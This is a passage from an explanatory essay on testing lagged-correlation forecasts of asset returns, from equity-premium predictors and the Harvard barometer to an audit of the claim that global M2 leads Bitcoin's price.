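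They also simulated stable relations to see how often the out-of-sample test would have detected them, given a significant result on the full record. The rates were 67%, 77% and 78% for the three single predictors that failed the test. Any one of them could easily have failed by bad luck. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them failing that way would be about 2%. The predictors overlap, so the true chance is higher, but bad luck still doesn't explain all three failures very well.

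### What sensible restrictions rescue

Campbell and Thompson replied in the same issue of the *Review of Financial Studies*. They argued that no sensible investor would have used some of these forecasts. In the early 1930s, for example, share prices were very low relative to earnings, which should point to high future returns. But the regression's slope had the wrong sign at the time, so it forecast that shares would do worse than the riskless rate. Campbell and Thompson added two rules:

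- If the estimated slope has the opposite sign from the one that theory implies, set it to zero.
- If the forecast of the equity premium is negative, set it to zero.

The rules almost always improved a forecast's R² and never made it worse. With the rules applied, all four ratios of company fundamentals to share prices and three variables based on government bond yields had an out-of-sample R² of at least 2% in yearly forecasts.

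For the price ratios, they also took the slope from a simple model of share values instead of estimating it. The monthly out-of-sample R² ranged from −0.66% to 0.32% with no restrictions, and from 0.24% to 0.97% with the theoretical slope. The theoretical slope helps even if the model is only roughly right, because a fixed slope adds no estimation noise.

One objection is that the "expected" sign came partly from the full record, which an investor in 1930 did not have. This matters little for price ratios, where the theory is old and clear, and more for variables such as inflation. An analyst who found a lead by scanning a cross-correlation function usually has no theory or other independent reason to expect a particular slope, and so can use only the second restriction, and only for an asset that should earn a premium.

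### The update

Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021. They added 29 variables from 26 papers published after the first study. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even on the full record, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. A small number still did reasonably well.

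In an earlier draft, with data to 2020, only five of the 46 variables, old and new, were still statistically significant predictors, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *46 Possible Stock Market Strategies from Academics Get a Retest*. In simple trading strategies, none of the five did significantly better than buying and holding shares, and half of the 46 lost money in the simplest strategy.

Coding errors can't explain this, since the researchers reproduced the original findings of all but two of the 26 papers, and those two had data problems. The test was also easy for the new variables. Most of the data for each variable was the same data used to discover it, so each one only had to avoid failing badly in the few years added.

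### Checking that a lead is stable

One simple check is to estimate the slope separately on the two halves of the record. Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, list both slopes for every variable. Here are four of them:

| Predictor | Slope, first half | Slope, second half | R² on full record | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
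| Accruals in company accounts (yearly) | 4.70 | 7.16 | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| Investment relative to capital (quarterly) | −2.17 | −0.93 | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Equity share of new financing (yearly) | −8.05 | 2.03 | 3.7% | −15.7% |
| Consumption relative to wealth and income (quarterly) | 2.64 | −0.54 | 0.2% | −11.6% |

The two predictors whose slopes changed sign forecast very badly. The third row shows the only predictor that had succeeded in the original study. In another yearly version, its slope shrank almost to zero instead of changing sign, and its out-of-sample R² was −0.3%. Forecasts can also be poor when the slopes are similar. A quarterly predictor that Atanasov, Møller and Priestley proposed in 2020 had slopes of −1.84 and −1.57, but its out-of-sample R² was −1.2%.

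The analyst can also plot a running total, adding the benchmark's squared error at each date and subtracting the forecast's. The line rises whenever the forecast does better. In the ten-month example it goes to −7.0, −10.1, −9.8 and −8.9. Welch and Goyal want such a line to drift upward over the whole period and keep rising in recent decades, without depending on one unusual episode. The accruals variable would raise doubts on the last point, because most of its gains came from the fall in share prices between 2000 and 2002.

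A claimed lead needs a stable lag as well as a stable slope. The analyst can split the record into separate blocks, compute the whole cross-correlation function in each, and note the lag and sign of the peak. If the series are unrelated white noise and the lags range from 0 to 12 months, two blocks will peak at the same lag about 8% of the time and within one month of each other about 22% of the time. Three blocks will all peak at the same lag only about 0.6% of the time. Rough agreement between two blocks is therefore weak support for a lead, and exact agreement among three is strong support.

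The result is harder to interpret when blocks disagree about which lag has the highest correlation. With 60 months in a block, a chance correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so a real correlation of 0.2 will often be lower than the highest of the twelve chance ones. Even if the correlation is real, a peak that moves from two months to eleven leaves it unclear which lag to trade on.

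### The Harvard barometer

The most famous forecasting system built on lagged correlations was tested in 1929. Warren Persons, an economist and statistician, developed it at Harvard and first published it in 1919, according to HET Website, which describes him as a pioneer in removing trends and seasonal patterns from time series. Persons compared the cleaned series at different time offsets, using American data from before the First World War, and grouped them by the order in which they moved. This produced a chart of three curves, which users called A, B and C.

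Walter Friedman (2009) explains in *The Harvard Economic Service and the Problems of Forecasting* that curve A stood for speculation, B for business and C for banking. Speculation was supposed to turn first, business some months later, and banking last, so a fall in curve A was a warning that business would decline. From 1922 the Harvard Economic Service sold a weekly newsletter based on the chart and made agreements with economists abroad, including John Maynard Keynes. Persons (1922) wrote in a guide for readers, *Interpretation of the Index of General Business Conditions*, that the business cycle is "clearly revealed" by wave-like variations in the statistics.

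Persons left Harvard in 1928. Shortly after the stock market crash of October 1929, the service told its subscribers that a depression as severe as the one of 1920–21 was very unlikely. It kept expecting a recovery as the economy shrank, and closed within a few years.

Dominguez, Fair and Shapiro (1988), in *Forecasting the Depression*, found that later statistical methods could not have predicted the Depression from the data available to forecasters at the time, or from modern historical series. They analyzed the data that the Harvard forecasters had collected and the data of Irving Fisher, a Yale economist who was also forecasting then. Both sets of forecasters were systematically too optimistic, but nothing in the data suggested that their optimism was unwarranted. Persons had estimated the lags from earlier cycles, none of which included a depression on that scale.

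So the barometer's collapse is poor evidence that its leads were spurious. Some such leads have lasted. The economist Geoffrey Moore drew up a list of American leading and lagging indicators in 1950, using data from before 1938. When he checked it in 1979 against the business cycles since 1948, the leading indicators had still turned first. But a forecaster who knows which series turns first still doesn't know how deep the next recession will be, which is what the subscribers needed to know in 1929.

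### Leads estimated again every quarter

Instead of fixing the lags once, an analyst can keep estimating them from recent data. Croce, Marchuk and Schlag (2019), in *The Leading Premium*, did this for 30 American industries from 1972 to 2012:

1. Each quarter, take the last 20 quarters of growth in an industry's operating income and in national output (GDP).
2. Correlate the two at every offset from four quarters ahead to four quarters behind.
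3. Record the offset with the strongest correlation, positive or negative, as the industry's lead or lag.
4. Buy shares in the fifth of industries with the longest leads, and sell short the fifth with the longest lags.
5. Repeat the next quarter.

Each industry is chosen using only earlier data, so the returns that follow are out of sample. The leading industries earned 4.2% a year more than the lagging ones, with a standard error of 1.8%. The gap was 3.2% with 38 industries and 4.3% with 49.

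The leads were not stable. Information technology became a leading industry during the boom of the late 1990s, real estate led in the early 2000s, and finance moved toward the lead after 2005. The typical industry changed groups about once a year. Some of this change must be noise, because with 20 observations and nine offsets, the strongest correlation between two unrelated white-noise series is typically about 0.4. But when Croce and colleagues kept only the half of each group with the strongest correlations, the gap in returns widened to 5.2%, as expected if the correlations contain some real information about timing.

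Croce and colleagues argue that investors demand a higher return on leading industries because news about the economy hits them first, while holders of lagging industries get a warning. If so, the strategy does not rely on slow traders, and the gap in returns could persist after everyone knows about it. An investor copying the method would still have to wait for company accounts and GDP figures, which arrive after the quarter ends, and later revisions to GDP could change which industries seem to lead.

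### The break-even trading cost

A forecast can be accurate and still lose money if using it requires too much trading. The break-even cost is the cost per dollar traded at which the gain disappears:

break-even cost = average gain per period / amount traded per period

Both quantities are fractions of the investor's capital. The cost includes fees, half the gap between the buying and selling prices, and any price movement that the trade itself causes.

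Suppose an investor holds an asset when a signal is above its average and sells it short when the signal is below it. If the signal and the returns are normally distributed, the average gain from timing is about 0.8 × r × σ, where r is the lagged correlation and σ is the standard deviation of the asset's return. (The 0.8 is the average distance of a normal variable from its mean, in standard deviations.) Each time the signal changes sides, the investor trades twice the capital, once to close the old position and once to open the new one. A white-noise signal changes sides half the time, and a signal with an autocorrelation of 0.9 does so about 14% of the time.

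| Signal | r | σ | Gain per period | Traded per period | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, autocorrelation 0.9 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.32% | 0.29 | 1.1% |
| Monthly, white noise | 0.1 | 4% | 0.32% | 1.0 | 0.32% |
| Daily, white noise | 0.05 | 1% | 0.04% | 1.0 | 0.04% |

The two monthly signals forecast equally well, but the slower one would break even at more than three times the trading cost. The daily signal earns more over a year before costs, but a cost of four basis points per dollar traded would cancel its entire profit. Strategies that rely on leads of a second or less are far more vulnerable to trading costs, which is why the French futures strategy in the previous section lost money once it had to trade at the available prices.

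The strategy of Croce and colleagues gains 4.2% a year, with a reported turnover of 0.13 a quarter, measured as a fraction of total market value. If this means that 13% of each portfolio changes every quarter, the long and short portfolios each replace 52% of their holdings a year. Replacing a share takes a sale and a purchase, so the two portfolios together trade 2.08 times the value of one, and the break-even cost is 4.2%/2.08, or 2.0% of the value traded. If the fraction instead refers to the whole market, and each portfolio holds about a fifth of it, the trading is five times as heavy and the break-even cost is 0.4%. Both figures are well above the current cost of trading large American shares, but trading was much more expensive in the 1970s, and the investor also has to pay to borrow the shares sold short.

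The 4.2% gain is an estimate, so it is wise to repeat the calculation with a lower figure. At 2.4%, one standard error lower, the break-even costs fall to about 1.2% and 0.2%.

The gain from a strategy that moves in and out of the market should be measured against a simple alternative that needs little trading. Campbell and Thompson found that an investor with average risk tolerance would often have been willing to pay about 0.5% a year to use their restricted forecasts instead of the past average. If following the forecasts means trading twice the investor's capital each year, the break-even cost is 0.25% of the amount traded. Index funds cost much less than that to trade, but an investor who pays 0.25% or more gains nothing by following the forecasts.

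## An audit of one claim: the money supply and Bitcoin

The claim is usually that Bitcoin's price follows global M2, the combined M2 of the large economies converted into dollars, by about twelve weeks. Raoul Pal, founder of the research firm Global Macro Investor, is one prominent promoter. Many of the supporting figures come from firms that sell Bitcoin products or research, which is a reason to check how the firms calculated them, though not to dismiss them.

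### The case for the claim

There will never be more than 21 million bitcoins, and new ones appear on a fixed schedule, so extra demand can't increase the supply and has to raise the price. Chris Kuiper is vice president of research at Fidelity Digital Assets, the cryptocurrency arm of the investment company Fidelity. In *Bitcoin’s Potential as a Leading Macro Asset*, he argues that two of the biggest long-run drivers of demand for Bitcoin are expected inflation and liquidity, which is roughly the money available for spending and investing. The money supply is supposed to lead Bitcoin's price because new money begins as bank loans or government spending, and its owners may take weeks or months to move some of it into risky assets.

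If Bitcoin kept its share of the world's money, 2% more money would raise its price by 2%. CryptoSlate noted in April 2025 that global M2 had risen by about 2% since September 2024, while Bitcoin had risen by nearly 70%. Most of that gain needs another explanation, such as new buyers.

The long-run figures look very strong. Kuiper, in *Getting Off Zero*, reports an R² of 0.87 between global M2 and Bitcoin over 15 years. Kuiper's *Is the Macro Case for Bitcoin Unraveling?* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.86, or 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, and an R² of 0.86. 21Shares' *Will liquidity continue driving Bitcoin’s price?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.94 between M2 and Bitcoin's price for 2013 to 2024.

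Kuiper describes R² as the share of the change in Bitcoin's price that changes in M2 explain, and illustrates it with a chart of year-on-year changes. But the calculation most likely used the logarithms of the price and M2 levels, both of which rose for most of the period. The R² comes from the logarithmic calculation, since 0.86 is the square of 0.93, and year-on-year percentage changes are often negative, so they have no logarithm.

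If the 0.86 came from year-on-year changes, it would be impressive, since 15 years of monthly readings count as roughly 22 independent ones and the threshold would be about 0.41. If it came from levels that rise together, it means little. Using approximate average prices for each year since 2011, the logarithm of Bitcoin's price has a correlation of about 0.95 with the calendar year, so the date matches the price as well as the money supply does. Kuiper also found that the S&P 500 matches American M2 more closely than Bitcoin does, although companies can issue new shares. The Fidelity articles give no lag for any of these figures, so the figures don't show whether money moves first.

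CryptoSlate reported in 2024 that Bitcoin moved in the same direction as global liquidity in 83% of 12-month periods. Much of that agreement would occur even if the two were unrelated, because both usually rise. For example, if liquidity rose in 90% of periods and Bitcoin in 80%, they would move in the same direction 74% of the time by chance.

Cointegration, a long-run relationship that pulls two wandering series back together, is a better defense of using levels. Kokabian's *The M2-Bitcoin Elasticity* reports such a relationship between M2 and Bitcoin's price from January 2015 to April 2025. According to *Expert System for Bitcoin Forecasting* (Karthick T and Moharir, 2025), Kokabian estimates that 1% more M2 goes with a 2.65% higher price, and that 12% of any gap between the price and its long-run level closes each month. *Expert System* cites this in support of a global measure, but Kokabian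 studied only American M2. A gap that closes by 12% a month takes about five and a half months to halve, which describes a slow adjustment rather than a twelve-week lead.

### What goes into the total

Most countries publish their money supply once a month, but exchange rates move all day. FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, lists the yuan's exchange rate as a daily series and the OECD's money figures as monthly ones. Daily changes in a chart of global M2 therefore mostly reflect currency movements between money releases.

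Suppose the global money supply is $100 trillion, of which $80 trillion is in currencies other than the dollar. If those currencies gain 5% against the dollar, the total rises by $4 trillion, although no bank has created any money. If money normally grows by 0.5% a month, that increase looks like eight months of growth. Allianz's *Show me the money* warned of this in 2021 and excluded exchange-rate changes from its measure of global money growth.

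Bashir (2025), in *Is Global M2 Data Misleading Bitcoin Forecasts?*, reports a blunter version from an analyst known as TXMC, who called the daily series an inverse dollar exchange rate "95% of the time". TXMC gave no calculation for the 95%, but the error clearly inflates the correlation, because Bitcoin's price is also in dollars and a falling dollar tends to raise both series. In CryptoSlate's November 2025 data, the correlation with an index of the dollar's value was −0.71 for M2 and −0.58 for Bitcoin. Both figures compare levels, so they may exaggerate the relationships. The useful test is whether M2 improves a forecast that already includes the dollar. CryptoSlate's correlations can't show this because they compare the series only in pairs.

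Release dates cause a separate problem. When Bashir's article appeared on April 17, 2025, TXMC complained that many countries had not updated their figures beyond February, which had ended 48 days earlier. If a chart dates those figures by the month they describe, someone relying on an 84-day lead would have had 36 days left to act. Exchange rates are known immediately, so only the changes in global M2 that come from exchange rates, rather than from the money supply, offer the full 84 days.

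### CryptoSlate's figures for 2025

CryptoSlate's data run to November 20, 2025. At a shift of 84 days, the correlation between levels is 0.78. That is within the usual range for unrelated random walks, so it would be unremarkable even if the writer had not searched for the best lag.

With daily changes, the same-day correlation was 0.02. The highest correlation, 0.16 with M2 ahead by 42 days, is below the significance threshold even for a single test. If the two series were unrelated white noise, at least one of the 43 leads tested, from 0 to 42 days, would show a correlation of 0.16 or more about nine times in ten.

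The writer's rule excluded leads longer than 42 days, so the search could not have found the 84-day lead in daily changes even if that lead were real. A slow effect would also be nearly invisible in 162 daily changes. These figures therefore neither support nor refute the claim.

The dollar did slightly better. Its strongest correlation with Bitcoin's daily changes was −0.20, based on 129 pairs with the dollar leading by 33 days. This exceeds the threshold of 0.17 in magnitude for a single test, but a search over about 40 lags raises the threshold to about 0.28. In such a search, noise alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.20 in magnitude more than half the time.

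The correlation between levels did not last through the autumn. Up to Bitcoin's peak on October 6, 2025, the correlation with M2 at the 84-day shift was 0.89. From then to November 20 it was −0.49, because M2 kept rising as the price fell. Forty-five days of two trending series are weak evidence, and the −0.49 is no more reliable than the 0.89. CryptoSlate also calculated the correlation over a moving 180-day window. It reached 0.94 in December 2024 but was down to −0.16 on September 30, 2025, six days before the peak, so even the strong figure for the rally depends on the dates chosen.

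The pattern is plainer over a longer period. Between 2021 and April 2025, the 180-day correlation at a 90-day shift ranged from −0.90 to +0.95. Correlations between Yule's unrelated wandering series vary in much the same way over short stretches. Protos' *Bitcoin and M2* shows that the visual match also depends on the period charted. With M2 shifted by 100 days, the chart looks convincing when it starts in 2021, but when it starts in 2019, M2 soars two years before Bitcoin catches up.

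### Which lag

People who promote or use the claim disagree about how far Bitcoin lags behind the money supply. The values below come from Bashir's article, which includes figures from several analysts who post under pseudonyms; Newhedge's live chart, *Bitcoin vs Global M2 10-Week Lead*; Hajian's *The Liquidity Source That Leads Bitcoin*, a report from the trading firm Keyrock; and a self-published regression, *Impact of Global Money Supply on Bitcoin Price*.

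| Who | Lead of money over price | In days |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoSlate, daily changes | 42 days | 42 |
| Newhedge | 10 weeks | 70 |
| Mr. Wall Street | 10.7 to 15 weeks | 75–105 |
| Raoul Pal | 12 weeks | 84 |
| CryptoSlate, April 2025 | 90 days | 90 |
| Hajian | 13 weeks | 91 |
| Curb (for Solana, another cryptocurrency) | 100 days | 100 |
| Colin Talks Crypto | 15.4 weeks | 108 |
| *Impact of Global Money Supply on Bitcoin Price* | 4 months | about 120 |

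Some disagreement about the lead is normal, because a slow series like M2 gives a broad, flat correlation peak. The spread would be excusable if people used the chart only to say that money matters over a few months, but many use it to predict dates. In *The Curse of Global M2*, cryptocon uses the ten-week lead to predict a local high around May 23 and a possible low by late June. With the 15.4-week lead, the same money figures would put the high around June 30, about when cryptocon expects the low.

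A data scientist known as Sina, co-founder of the hedge fund 21st Capital, made the general objection in June 2025. NewsBTC's *Global M2 Can’t Predict Bitcoin Price, Says Quant Analyst* describes a video in which Sina tries leads of 80 and 108 days until the tops line up, and calls the result overfitting. Sina added that Bitcoin peaked 145 days before liquidity in the previous cycle. One pair of peaks can't show that Bitcoin leads, and traders who foresee easier money could also produce that order. But the mismatch is evidence against the claim if matching peaks are evidence for it.

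### A test on later prices

Unlike most promoters, Karthick T and Moharir tested forecasts on data not used for training. They trained neural networks on daily Bitcoin prices from January 2020 to January 21, 2025, and tested them on the next 120 days. One network also received the M2 of 18 economies, converted at daily exchange rates, at many lags up to 98 days.

At a horizon of 70 days, adding M2 to the network lowered its mean squared error by 89%, and the typical error fell from about $31,900 to $10,400. At seven days, a different network that used only past prices did better than the one with M2, as one would expect if the money supply affects Bitcoin's price slowly.

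The result is much weaker than the 89% makes it look. A 120-day window is too short for two separate 70-day forecasts, so all the long-horizon results describe one episode, a fall in March followed by a rebound. Karthick T and Moharir tested for luck by resampling the errors in 70-day blocks, but 120 days don't contain two such blocks. The competing networks were also erratic. One had a typical error of about $17,100 at 70 days and $56,400 at 63 days, so beating it is little evidence of skill. The comparison also leaves out the forecast that the price will stay where it is, which is hard to beat.

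Karthick T and Moharir write that including a 98-day lag moved the last usable date in their data set from August 27 back to May 21, 2025. This is puzzling because lagging a series normally removes rows from the start of a table, where there is no earlier value to use. Rows disappear from the end if each price is matched with later money figures, which would let the network use information from the future. Karthick T and Moharir say their design prevents this, and their code is public, so someone could check.

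### The forecast through 2026

In 2025, the twelve-week chart implied a Bitcoin price of about $200,000 by the end of the year, according to *U.S. Treasury Action to Blame for Bitcoin's Break From Global M2*, although its two lines had already diverged in mid-July. Bitcoin ended the year near $87,600, judging by the figures in *Bitcoin's Price Prediction* (Daodu, 2026).

There was an earlier warning in May 2025. When Bitcoin passed $100,000 that month, Pal's colleague Julien Bittel said that the M2 chart still pointed higher, but CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin’s surge above $100k still aligns with global M2 money supply increase* (2025) calculated that M2 with a 90-day lag had fallen by 0.16% since the start of the year, while Bitcoin had gained about 8%.

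In March 2026, CF Benchmarks' *The M2-Bitcoin Relationship* (2026) described the break in more detail. Over the previous twelve months, global M2 had grown by more than 12% and Bitcoin had fallen by roughly 12%. Several of the estimates above give the response to 1% more money, so it is easy to work out what they would have implied:

| Estimate | Price response to 1% more money | Implied response to 12% more |
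|---|---|---|
| Kokabian | 2.65% | +35% |
| *Impact of Global Money Supply on Bitcoin Price* | 6.28% | +104% |
| Hajian | 7.6% | +137% |
| CF Benchmarks | 11.3% | +260% |

The four estimates use different measures of money and different horizons, so the last column is only a rough guide. Still, they differ by a factor of four, and all have the wrong sign for that year.

CF Benchmarks, which publishes cryptocurrency price indexes, expects the gap to close. Its regression gives Bitcoin a fair value of about $136,000, against a price of $74,000 at the time, and the company says that every large gap in the past decade eventually closed in the direction of the liquidity trend. One reason to doubt this forecast is that the regression uses a moving four-year window. If the price stays low, low prices gradually fill the window and the fair value falls toward them, so the gap can close without the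 price recovering.

CF Benchmarks also calls the gap one of the most extreme in its data, but by its own measure the price in February 2026 was only 1.31 standard deviations below fair value, a smaller gap than the 1.48 above it in January 2025. If those figures refer to the logarithm of the price, one standard deviation either side of $136,000 runs from about $80,000 to $230,000, which is too wide a range to support a price target.

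Kuiper's 2026 article for Fidelity found the same break. It reports that the correlation between changes in Bitcoin's price and in global M2 over a moving 24-month window had fallen from strongly positive to negative. It also reports that the correlation over the full record had not meaningfully changed and had even risen since late 2024. A correlation that rises while the relation it measures is failing mostly reflects the old trend, and it would give investors poor warning.

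People were still using the chart to set price targets in October 2026. Daodu reports that Bill Barhydt, head of the cryptocurrency firm Abra, said on a podcast that month that the M2 charts put Bitcoin at around $250,000 to $300,000. The price on October 11 was $82,965, up 12% from March, which is about a seventh of the rise needed to reach CF Benchmarks' $136,000. Barhydt also cited another speaker's claim that Bitcoin must reach $300,000 within 24 months, a gain of about 260%. Daodu objects that whoever draws the chart chooses the number of weeks of lag, and with it the "fair" price.

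### Whether M2 is the wrong measure

Kuiper responds to the break by saying that M2 may no longer measure the liquidity that matters. M2 dates from 1971 and counts cash and deposits, but much of today's financing runs through derivatives and through repo markets, where firms take short-term loans against securities. Kuiper also suggests that spending on AI data centers may be absorbing money that would otherwise have gone into financial assets. He notes that the dollar had risen by about 5% and oil by nearly 40% since Bitcoin's peak.

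Pal's narrower explanation, reported in Digital Money Box's *Crypto Isn’t Broken, It’s A US Liquidity Squeeze, Says Raoul Pal*, is a temporary shortage of dollars caused by the way the US Treasury manages its cash and by a government shutdown. Canary Capital's *From Exponential Asset to Macro Instrument* instead argues that larger and more established assets respond more slowly to the economy.

These explanations are plausible, and M2 is a crude measure, but they came after the forecast failed. Some also fit other markets badly. CF Benchmarks found that gold had gained nearly 89% since early 2025 and global shares more than 21%, in line with growing M2. Those gains would be surprising if data centers were drawing money away from financial assets in general, so an explanation needs to cover why Bitcoin in particular did not share in them.

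Hajian offers the most developed alternative, and partly uses changes instead of levels. Hajian's liquidity index, which combines central bank assets, broad money and American bank credit, accounts for 93% of Bitcoin's long-run variance. Hajian concedes that some of this reflects both series rising over time, and that it doesn't prove that one drives the other. From 2021 onward, the correlation with Bitcoin at the best lead was 0.26 for the index, 0.54 for money released from two Federal Reserve facilities, and 0.80 for Treasury bills, the government's short-term debt, which led by about eight months. Hajian proposes that the government spends the money it raises from bills, and the recipients gradually invest some of it.

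The correlation of 0.26 is weak. If it comes from overlapping 12-week changes, as in one of Hajian's charts, five years of weekly data count as about 32 independent observations, and the significance threshold for a single test is about 0.34. The correlation of 0.80 is harder to dismiss, but if both series are 12-month changes, as the quoted issuance figures suggest, five years hold only seven or eight independent observations. The p-value for a single test would then be about 0.02. Multiplying by four, because Hajian tried four sources of liquidity, gives about 0.09, without allowing for the search over lags.

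Replacing M2 with Treasury bills continues the same search, so only later data can show whether it was a good choice. Hajian predicts that Treasury bill issuance will pick up toward $600–800 billion a year from the middle of 2026, and that the effect on Bitcoin will appear in late 2026 or early 2027. A fair test would first check that issuance rose, then compare the size of Bitcoin's move with what the 2021–2026 relation implies. A rise in Bitcoin alone would prove little, since by Kuiper's count it gained in seven of the last ten calendar years. The 0.80 correlation is based on so few independent observations that one clear miss would weaken it considerably.

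Promoters of the original claim about M2 could test it in a similar way. They would have to commit in advance to one lead, such as twelve weeks, and to an M2 total calculated at fixed exchange rates, with each figure dated by when it was published. Each month they would forecast Bitcoin's return for the next month and compare their errors with those of a forecast based on the past average. If the correlation were as high as 0.5, about 31 months of forecasts would probably be enough to detect it. If it were 0.1, which is closer to what one could plausibly expect from a free public series, the test would take 65 years.
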